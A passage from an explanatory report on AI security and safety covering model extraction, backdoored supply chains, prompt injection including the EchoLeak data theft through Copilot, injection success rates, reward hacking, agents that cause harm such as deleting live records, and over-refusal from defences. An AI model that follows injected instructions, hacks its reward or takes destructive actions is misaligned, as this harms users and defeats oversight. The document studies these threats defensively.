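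Criminals often use cruder methods than mathematically optimal attacks, so a defence that stops only optimal attacks would miss much of what people try. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US state agencies. People wore masks or presented pictures or videos of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues also describe 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by simple means such as cropping and blurring images.

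### Stolen models and tampered parts

An attacker can learn about a model from its answers, and sometimes copy it. A linear model with 20 weights and a constant has 21 unknowns, so an attacker can calculate them all from exact numerical answers to 21 well-chosen queries. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment that took 1,150 queries and less than ten minutes to copy a credit-risk model hosted by the company BigML.

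Large neural networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that exact extraction is impossible, and another that even reproducing a model's behaviour is computationally prohibitive in general. An attacker can still use an imperfect copy to prepare other attacks. Providers can limit queries or look for suspicious ones, but a patient attacker can spread queries over many accounts.

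A model's answers can also reveal its training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reconstructed faces from a recognition model using only people's names and access to the model. Paid workers then picked the right person out of a line-up with 95 percent accuracy. *Differential privacy*, a method that usually adds noise during training, limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. It often makes the model less accurate, and it does not stop someone from copying the model.

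In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component before the victim receives it. Many developers download a trained model and adapt it, so one tampered model can affect many products. A publisher can post a digital fingerprint of the model file, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a check of models for Caffe, a machine-learning toolkit, that found one model with the wrong fingerprint and 22 with none. A matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, so it can't reveal a backdoor the publisher planted. Such a backdoor can survive further training by the customer.

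### Instructions and data in the same stream

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise today's email. The assistant's software joins the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the emails into one sequence for the language model. In a prompt injection attack, one of the emails contains an attacker's instructions, and the model follows them.

The software can mark where the emails begin and end. But *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that the model still receives everything as effectively a single stream, and the markers are not enough to prevent confusion. Developers can train the model to prioritize its user's instructions, but this produces a strong tendency rather than a fixed rule, so an attacker can search for wording that defeats it.

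Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form that asks for something else, such as a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending their own command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. Current language models have no equivalent separation, and it would be hard to add one without making the assistant less useful. The emails have to influence the summary, and users sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a manual.

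### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. The attack, called EchoLeak, began when an outsider sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with confidential material. The instructions then made Copilot put some of the material into a web address, and software requested that address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

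The attack got past all three of Copilot's defences with a single email, although they had seemed to provide separate layers of protection. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, a filter for injected instructions did not recognise the email as an attack, and a rule for removing outside links missed the format that the attackers used. A third defence blocked requests to unfamiliar sites but allowed a Microsoft service that could pass the request on.

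SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025 and published an advisory in June, which rated the flaw critical. The company stated that attackers had not obtained users' data, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". In their catalogue of agent incidents, Kumar and colleagues therefore class EchoLeak as demonstrated, with no documented harm to customers. They also qualify the label "zero-click", because the victim did not have to click on anything in the email but did have to use Copilot.

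### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic publishes detailed test results for prompt injection in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The results show how much the attacks' success rate depends on the setting and the number of attempts. In the table, "safeguards" means protections added around the model.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
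| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mixed benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
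| Claude Opus 5 | Mixed benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mixed benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 results, which date from February 2026. Opus 4.8 did worse in coding tests than its predecessor, but VentureBeat notes that the attacker in the Opus 4.8 test used a tool that adapts to the model's responses, so the two tests may not be equally hard. According to TechFeed, the mixed benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks across coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic, whose own model did well on the benchmark, developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes.

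The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5, from July 2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. This is a large improvement, but it does not show that the risk is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, 0 successes in 129 would be consistent with attacks working in up to about 2.3 percent of all such scenarios. Real attackers also look for the weak cases. Even an attacker who succeeds only 0.2 percent of the time would gain control of 200 assistants by sending the same email to 100,000 of them.

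Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent. In an earlier Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63 percent of the time. With independent attempts, that would have been over 99 percent. Some tasks are probably much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts on them rarely help.

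TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content than when testers typed them into the chat.

### Why there is often no patch

To fix an ordinary software bug, a programmer finds the faulty lines, rewrites them, and checks that the attack no longer works. Engineers can fix some of the weaknesses used in the EchoLeak attack this way, by rewriting a rule about links or shortening a list of permitted sites. They have no similar way to remove a model's tendency to follow instructions in an email.

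The simple sign reader is hard to fix because its weakness comes from 10,000 weights, none of which is wrong. Halving all of them would reduce the effect of the attack to 0.5, but it would also reduce the sign's score to 0.4, so the attack would still succeed. Developers can retrain a model on the altered picture, but the attacker can then solve the same maximisation problem against the new model.

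Adding a detector for adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the system) does not avoid the problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting them is as hard as classifying them correctly. They also describe studies in which researchers defeated 10 detection methods and 13 other published defences, many of which had looked effective against weaker attacks. Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms.

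### Defences and their limits

Defenders usually start with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can do. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft began requiring one from all its engineers who build machine-learning systems. A threat model for an email assistant would note that anyone can feed text to the model by sending a message. A threat model's usefulness depends on whether its assumptions are realistic. Much research on road signs assumes an attacker who makes tiny changes to pixels, but Siva Kumar and colleagues cite the objection that a stop sign is more likely to be knocked down by the wind than attacked this way.

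*Adversarial training* builds the attack into the training process. For each example, the developer finds the worst allowed alteration and trains the model to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training is one of the few defences against evasion that have remained effective. It takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to attack the model repeatedly during training, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. It also protects mainly against the kinds of alteration used in training.

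A certified bound guarantees that no alteration below a certain size can change an answer. For the simple sign reader, the guarantee is easy to calculate. The attacker can lower the score by at most 1, so a sign that scores 1.2 is safe. For large image models, developers can use *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the top answer has probability $p$ of more than one half, the answer cannot change as long as

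$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the limit is about 0.58. In a 10,000-pixel picture, the guarantee covers an invisible change of 0.0058 to every pixel. But turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, so the guarantee does not cover even a very small sticker.

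There is no comparable guarantee of how a language model will handle a hostile email, so designers try to limit what the email can make the model do. One approach uses two models. The first reads the email but has no tools, and can return only a narrow kind of answer, such as a proposed meeting time. The second can use the calendar but never sees the email. An attacker might still get a meeting scheduled at the wrong time, but could not make the assistant forward confidential files. However, the assistant can no longer do tasks that require unrestricted use of the email's contents.

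*Least privilege* means giving a system only the access its task requires. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. For example, a research assistant that browses the web may not need access to the company's files. It is difficult to be sure that data has no way out. Copilot's designers had restricted outgoing requests, but data could still leave through a permitted service.

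Restricting a model's access to tools and private data also doesn't prevent attackers from manipulating its answers. Rescorla cites the 2025 discovery of 18 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review. A model without that access could still follow the instructions, because it would only have to write the review.

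## Whether a remedy for one source works against the others

In 2017 Ian Goodfellow, then a research scientist at Google Brain, argued that security techniques offer a path to AI safety in general. He reasoned that if a method stops even a malicious attacker from making an AI system do something undesirable, the system is even less likely to do it unprompted (quoted in Conn, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence*). If he is right, defending a system against hacking also gives some protection against design faults and accidents.

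### What a guarantee against attackers covers

The argument rests on the fact that an average cannot exceed its largest term. Let $A$ be a set of inputs, $y$ the right answer for input $x$, and $P$ any distribution over $A$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\ \le\ \max_{x\in A}\ \ell(f(x),y)$$

The expected loss when inputs arrive by chance cannot exceed the loss when an attacker picks the worst one, provided the attacker could have picked any of those inputs. For example, the certified bound on the simple sign reader covers camera noise as well as attacks, as long as the noise changes no pixel by more than the attacker could.

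The guarantee ends at the edge of $A$. Suppose a defence keeps misreadings to 5 percent even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture, but 10 percent of signs are in snow that changes the pixels by more than the limit. The most that follows is an overall error rate below

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 14.5\%$$

which allows for the car misreading every snowy sign.

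The inequality also requires the same measure of loss on both sides. If a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings and then makes it impossible to talk the chatbot out of its highest-rated answer, it will reliably flatter people. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this risk in their own method, which trains a model to give the same answer however the question is presented. Because the method could make a model consistently unsafe, they trained only on questions that the model already handled well.

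Goodfellow assumed a method that stops attackers, but most real defences only hinder them. If a defence cuts the success rate of attacks from 90 to 40 percent, the inequality implies only that the ordinary error rate is below 40 percent, which the developer probably knew already. Researchers need experiments to find out whether partial defences also prevent accidents.

### A fault that appears once in a million uses

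A low average failure rate does not limit the worst case. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fault that people trigger by accident once in a million times, but that an attacker who controls the trigger can exploit every time.

A developer who runs 100,000 random tests has a 90 percent chance of never seeing this fault. It takes about three million tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million. Suppose the developer has done all that testing, and the accidental rate $p$ really is one in a million. If a share $a$ of all uses then comes from attackers who know the trigger, the failure rate becomes

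$$(1-a)\,p + a$$

One attack per million uses doubles the failure rate, and one per 10,000 makes it about 100 times as high. The developer's estimate was correct for the people who had been using the system, but it fails when attackers change the mix of uses, which can happen overnight if somebody posts the trigger online. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend estimating accident rates from past frequencies, which are fairly stable, and analysing attacks by their worst case.

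Small tests can also mislead developers about accidents when a product becomes very popular. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test request is to produce a bad answer, then use the highest of these probabilities to predict what will happen with more requests. Their forecasts can work for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they tested. But a forecast based on ordinary requests does not cover someone who deliberately looks for the worst one.

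Developers can use the same kind of search to find accidents. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly rewrites harmless instructions for an agent, learning from each failed attempt, until one leads to harm. The instructions have to stay realistic and innocent, so any resulting harm could happen to an ordinary user. Random testing would be unlikely to find these cases.

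### Evidence from images

The best-known evidence for Goodfellow's view comes from a defence he helped design, which other researchers soon defeated. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) trains an image model to give similar scores to a picture and an attacked version of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested a model trained this way on sequences of pictures in which noise, blur, weather or movement slightly changed each frame. The model changed its answer 41 percent less often than a model without the defence. They concluded that a defence of little use against a determined attacker can still be valuable against ordinary disturbances.

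That figure measures stability, however, and a model can be perfectly stable while giving the same wrong answer to every frame. The evidence on accuracy is less favourable. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that a model another team had trained against attacks was much less accurate than an ordinary model on most kinds of corrupted picture. When they instead trained a model with random noise added to half of the pictures, it improved on many kinds of corrupted picture and slightly on attacked ones.

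Earlier teams had trained with noise and seen little benefit. Rusak and colleagues found that the amount of noise matters a great deal, and some of the earlier teams had used far more than they did. Rusak's team also trained a second network to generate the noise that most confused the image model. When that network could produce small, snow-like patterns across neighbouring pixels, training against it made the image model better at recognising objects in snow. This suggests that protection carries over when the attack used in training looks like the accident, which fits the condition that both must fall within the same set of inputs.

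### Evidence from language models

The clearest success in language models is a defence against attackers that also reduces reward hacking. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score as the objective $R$ for a chatbot. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that the chatbot then acts like an attacker, because training pushes it towards any answer the reward model scores too highly.

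In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech trained a model to write bad answers that a reward model would score highly. It succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against leading reward models, some of which gave high scores to answers without punctuation or with random text in the middle. The team added about 1,000 such answers to the reward model's training data, marked as worse than ordinary ones, and after two rounds the attack stopped working. Developers could then train a chatbot for three times as many steps before reward hacking began.

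Tamber and colleagues found a smaller benefit. A judging model rated the chatbot trained with their hardened reward model better in 46.5 percent of comparisons and the one trained with an ordinary reward model better in 42.5 percent, with the rest tied. Goodfellow's argument applies unusually well to reward models, because the attacker and the training process search the same space of answers for the same mistakes.

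Protection against one attack often fails against another, even within a single model. Tamber and colleagues also tested models that rank search results, and found that adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised its score in 21.1 percent of cases. Training against typing errors and similar small edits did not lower this rate, which was 23.0 percent afterward. Training against added sentences cut it to 0.2 percent but did not protect against small edits. Combining the methods helped against both, though small edits still succeeded 80.8 percent of the time when the attacker could make hundreds of attempts.

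Irpan and colleagues used the same technique against both flattery and jailbreaks. They recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained it to give the same answer when the question came with a user's mistaken opinion or a jailbreak attached. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the technique reduced flattery, and in one test it cut the jailbreak success rate from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. The team trained for each problem separately, so the experiment does not show that reducing flattery prevents jailbreaks. *IH-Challenge* (2026), however, reports that training GPT-5 Mini to follow the right instruction when instructions conflict also made it better at resisting prompt injection and applying developers' safety rules.

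### Agents that resist attackers and still cause accidents

Agents provide the most direct test of Goodfellow's argument. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline simulations. Nearly all the simulations had a matched version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. The table shows the share of sessions in which each model caused harm when the hazard was present. In the matched versions, that share was at most 1 percent for each group in the table.

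| Model | No attacker | Injected instructions | Tampered tools or packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with injected instructions, but it caused harm in about a quarter of the sessions without an attacker. The two groups contain different tasks, so small differences between them mean little, but resistance to injection clearly did not prevent accidents. In the simulation of the Replit deletion, for example, there are no suspicious instructions, so a model's training to distrust them doesn't help. The agent has to fix a bug, and running the project's tests to check the fix wipes 1,206 records because the tests share a database with the live product.

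Resistance to injected instructions also did not protect the models from other attacks. All five did worst with tampered components, although some of these did damage as soon as an agent used them, so the model had little to decide. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models in 41,824 attacks, similarly found that filters built to catch unsafe chat messages work poorly on attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

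Wang and colleagues prevented many of the accidents by following each tool's output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, on tasks where the five models had otherwise caused harm at least 85 percent of the time. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard made little difference. But somebody has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and a developer who knows that the tests wipe the live database can run them on a separate one instead.

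Controls outside the model should carry over better from one source of failure to another, because they do not depend on why the agent chose an action. A confirmation step can stop a deletion whether the agent misunderstood its task or obeyed a malicious email. When a simulated user approved only the actions the task called for, none of 135 sessions caused harm. Real users are less careful, and the step also interfered with the work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

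Automatic checks on an agent's tools, such as spending caps and lists of forbidden actions, worked well against the incidents as reported, with harm occurring in 3.6 percent of sessions across the five models. When the researchers rewrote some of the attacks to get around the checks, harm occurred in 28 percent. In one case they moved data to a web address that was not on the list of forbidden addresses, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it every time. A developer who had tested only the original incidents would have greatly overestimated the protection.

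### Where remedies conflict

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary pictures, so a developer has to weigh errors on those against errors on attacked ones. Suppose an ordinary sign reader misreads 2 percent of normal signs and 90 percent of attacked ones, while one hardened by adversarial training misreads 8 and 40 percent. The hardened reader makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers have altered more than about 11 percent of the signs. On most roads the ordinary reader would be safer, unless the attacked signs are at the most dangerous junctions.

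This trade-off does not always occur. Tamber and colleagues' search models did slightly better at their ordinary task after hardening, and their reward models did about as well as before.

For chatbots and agents, the drawback of a defence is usually that it makes them refuse harmless requests. With Irpan and colleagues' strongest defence against jailbreaks, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75.5 percent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, and 5.7 percent of jailbreaks still worked. With a gentler version, it answered 88.3 percent of those requests, but 38.1 percent of jailbreaks worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a defence that refuses many harmless actions may make an agent useless.

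Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that agents cannot escape this conflict because whether it is right to share information depends on the context, and an attacker can always invent a context in which sharing looks legitimate. For example, an email might appear to come from a travelling manager who wants the payroll file sent to a private address. Some such emails are real, so a rule strict enough to block every fake one will also block some real ones. Phoning the manager would settle the matter, but the agent would lose some of the speed that makes it useful.

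Openness helps both auditors and attackers. The faults in Idaho's care formula stayed hidden until a court case because the formula was secret. Outside researchers can test a model more thoroughly if they can see its internal settings, but so can attackers. Qi and colleagues describe the same problem with nuclear weapons. The United States found it easier to share techniques for preventing accidents than techniques for keeping intruders out, because sharing security techniques could reveal weaknesses in its own defences. Tamber and colleagues published their attack code so that others could test their models, but acknowledged that people could also use it to manipulate search results. With ordinary software, researchers can wait for a fix before they publish, as they did with EchoLeak, but waiting works less well when nobody knows how to fix a model's weakness.

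Redundancy protects against independent faults. If a car has three sign readers that each misread 1 percent of signs independently, and it follows the majority, at least two will be wrong on about 0.03 percent of signs. But if all three are copies of one model, a sticker that makes one misread a sign will make the others misread it too, and the vote won't catch the error.

Using different models gives limited protection because they can fail in the same cases. In Wang and colleagues' tests, all five models, from four companies, caused harm in the same 18 of the 108 simulations. If they had failed independently, all five would have caused harm together in about two simulations at most. Differences between the simulations explained 75 percent of the variation in harm, and differences between the models only 2 percent. A vote among the five could easily have approved the harmful step in those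 18 cases. Reward models have the same weakness. Bukharin and colleagues cite several studies in which combining reward models slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it, since a chatbot in training can find answers that all the reward models overrate.

Redundancy works better against attackers when the copies do not share the part under attack. This is why voting among models trained on separate data limits the effect of poisoning. Similarly, a backup that an agent cannot delete helps protect against both a mistaken agent and a hijacked one.

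### Remedies by source

The person best able to prevent a failure is often not the one who introduced the fault. A company that installs an email assistant usually cannot retrain the model, but it can decide which files the assistant may open.

| Source | How to detect it | Main remedy | Who must act | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data corrupted by accident | Second annotators, models that flag doubtful records, outside counts of missing records | Correct the records and replace faulty equipment | Data collectors and model developers | Mistakes that annotators and checking models share |
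| Poisoned data | Records of where data came from, filters, checks on the finished model's answers | Remove bad sources, or let models trained on separate data vote | Dataset publishers and model developers | Triggers that nobody knows to test |
| Wrong objective | People who judge the highest-scoring answers without seeing the scores | Rewrite the objective and train the reward model against attacks | Model developers | Bad answers that also fool the judges |
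| Wrong goal learned from a sound objective | Tests in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour | More varied training | Model developers | Coincidences in the training data that nobody noticed |
| Poor system design | Hazard analysis, separate scores for each condition, trial runs | Limited permissions, backups and workable human oversight | Product builders and the organisations that use the product | Hazards that nobody listed |
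| Attacks on a system in use | Testers who adapt their attacks to the defences | Limited access, confirmation of risky actions, training against attacks | Model developers, product builders and the organisations that use the product | Attacks outside the threat model, and false requests that look legitimate |

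## How safety differs from reliability

Most remedies for corrupted data, poor design and hacking improve what engineers call *reliability*, the probability that a system performs its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions. *Safety*, in the engineering sense, is freedom from unacceptable harm. Reliability doesn't guarantee safety, because a system can hurt people while meeting its specification. Nor does every unreliable system cause harm, since even daily failures can be harmless.

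### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the best-known argument for distinguishing safety from reliability in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed in 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced false signals, as expected. The software interpreted these signals as a sign of touchdown and switched off the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

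Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. Making parts more reliable does not prevent such accidents. She thinks these accidents are becoming more common because designers can no longer foresee or test every interaction in a complex system. The Tempe crash fits her description because Uber intended both the one-second pause and the disabling of emergency braking.

Leveson counts something as a failure only if a part or system does not perform its intended function, so no part of the lander failed. By the broader definition of Avizienis and colleagues, the lander did fail, because its specification was inadequate.

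A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe. Leveson describes a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. The plant fulfils its mission but violates a constraint on how it may do so.

A system can also be unreliable but safe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks will delay trains, but its failure won't cause a collision. The same is true of people. Operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that did not suit the situation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, operators followed their training, and this led them into the accident.

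Making a system more reliable can also make it more dangerous. A gas tank with thicker walls bursts less often, but when it does, the higher pressure causes a worse explosion. The textbook chapter *Safety* suggests adding a valve that releases gas before the pressure gets that high, which can make even a thinner tank safer.

Added protection can also cause accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a piece of zirconium that engineers installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Leveson and her colleagues prefer to remove hazards or limit the damage, which does not always require predicting the cause. For example, a ship's designer can provide lifeboats without listing every way the ship might sink.

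### A less reliable shuttle that is safer

Suppose a town is choosing between two driverless shuttles. The bold shuttle rarely fails, but it often keeps moving when it does. The cautious shuttle stops at the kerb whenever it is unsure, which counts as a failure because it has not finished the trip. Let $\lambda$ be the chance of a failure on each trip, $d$ the share of failures that are dangerous, and $s$ the average harm from a dangerous failure, in days of injury. The expected harm per trip is

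$$H = \lambda \times d \times s$$

The numbers are invented.

| | Bold shuttle | Cautious shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, $\lambda$ | 1 in 10,000 trips | 1 in 100 trips |
| Dangerous share of failures, $d$ | 50% | 0.1% |
| Harm per dangerous failure, $s$ | 100 days | 20 days |
| Failures in a million trips | 100 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous failures in a million trips | 50 | 10 |
| Expected harm in a million trips | 5,000 days | 200 days |

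The cautious shuttle fails 100 times as often but causes one twenty-fifth of the harm. It would be the safer choice as long as fewer than 2.5 percent of its failures were dangerous. Its frequent failures also make that share easier to check. If the town saw 120 failures, none of them dangerous, it could be about 95 percent confident that the share was below 2.5 percent. The cautious shuttle would take about 12,000 trips to fail 120 times, and the bold one would take about 1.2 million.

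Leveson might object to this calculation. She argues that probability is unknowable, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI. The shuttle figures do assume that the town's streets and traffic stay as they were during the trial, but the calculation still shows what the town needs to find out besides the failure rate.

### When stopping is dangerous

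The table leaves out any harm from unfinished trips. If the shuttles carried patients to hospital, a stop could delay treatment. The harm from the cautious shuttle's 9,940 extra stops would outweigh its advantage once the average stop caused about half a day of injury. That would happen if roughly one stop in 200 did as much damage as a dangerous failure of the bold shuttle.

Reliability matters even more when a system exists only to act in an emergency. Courtois (1997), in *Safety, Reliability and Software Based System Requirements*, gives the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The plant is unsafe if the software is too likely to do nothing when a shutdown is needed. An aircraft's flight control system poses a different problem because it has no safe state to switch to.

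Courtois accepts much of Leveson's argument and borrows an example from her earlier work. A household fuse fails at most about once in a million years of use, but people choose the wrong fuse setting or replace the fuse with copper wire about once in a thousand years. Even a perfect fuse would therefore remove only about 0.1 percent of the combined risk.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, applies a lesson from Leveson to AI: high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". This is true of reliability in general, but safety does require a particular function to be reliable if people are in danger whenever it is missing.

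### How carmakers divide the problem

The car industry has separate standards for the different ways a car's electronics can cause harm. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit that applies the brakes. Engineers using it rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily the driver could keep control. A frequent but harmless fault therefore gets less attention than a rare one that could kill.

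A working camera can still miss a stop sign in heavy snow. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers failures like this, where a function is inadequate even though nothing has broken. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. The Tempe crash would fall mostly under this standard, a preliminary version of which was published the year after the crash. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cyberattacks.

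ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their training data. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full standard.

| Document | What it covers | Example | Closest of the three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | A software bug loses the command to brake | Poor design, though worn-out hardware may fit none of the three |
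| ISO 21448 | Functions that are inadequate with nothing broken | Nobody tested the sign reader in snow | Poor design |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks | Someone alters the sign reader's software remotely | Hacking |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors and inadequate outputs of AI components | Mislabelled photographs teach the sign reader the wrong sign | Corrupted data and poor design |

The standards divide poor design into malfunctions and inadequate functions, which is useful because engineers look for them in different ways. An engineer can look for a malfunction by comparing a part with its specification. To find an inadequate function, someone has to question the specification itself and search for conditions nobody has thought of.

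Safety and reliability are harder to separate in learned components, which often have no full specification, meaning a written account of what they should do. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, explains that engineers normally verify a program by comparing its behaviour with its specification. In machine learning, the developers' choice of data and training objective takes the place of the specification, so there may be no separate standard to compare the model with.

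If a car's sign reader misses a stop sign half hidden by leaves, it is hard to say whether it has malfunctioned, because nobody specified which partly hidden signs it must recognise. Corrupted data make this even harder to judge. If the training photographs are the only specification, a model trained on mislabelled stop signs meets that specification when it misreads them. An attack that uses a sticker on a stop sign is also hard to classify, since it never touches the car's electronics and works because the sign reader is inadequate.

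Courtois wanted safety engineers to put every safety need into the specification, so that programmers only had to implement it reliably. Nobody can fully specify these needs for a model that learns from examples. As a partial substitute, Kroll and Berzins describe setting limits within which any learned behaviour would be safe. For example, a car could stay below 20 mph near a school whatever its sign reader reports. That protection also relies on assumptions, such as an up-to-date map of schools.

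Leveson's method of analysis treats managers, regulators and machines as parts of one system of control. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists as an open question whether the method needs to change for AI systems, because developers often specify them by example.

### NIST's list of characteristics

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient". It should also be transparent and accountable, produce results people can understand, protect privacy, and manage harmful bias.

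A system is *valid* if there is evidence that it meets the requirements of its intended use, and *reliable* if it performs as required without failure for a given time under given conditions. It is *safe* if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. It is *secure* if it prevents unauthorised access and use, and *resilient* if it withstands unexpected events or fails gracefully.

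NIST describes "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and shows it in its diagram as the base for the other characteristics. This doesn't contradict Leveson, who was writing about safety alone. The cautious shuttle is safe but not trustworthy in NIST's sense, because nobody can count on it to arrive.

These characteristics are properties that a system may lack, and they do not correspond one to one with corrupted data, poor design and hacking, which are causes of failure. NIST treats data poisoning as a security concern, but accidental labelling errors would mainly affect validity and reliability. A mislabelled stop sign in the training data can also make a self-driving car unsafe.

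Other guides divide the subject differently. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gives reliability its own heading and pairs safety with security. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) puts accuracy, reliability, security and robustness together under safety, which is closer to the definition of safety as the prevention of failures from corrupted data, poor design and hacking.

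NIST is revising its framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the changes the White House ordered in July 2025 would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and do not concern the distinction between reliability and safety.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

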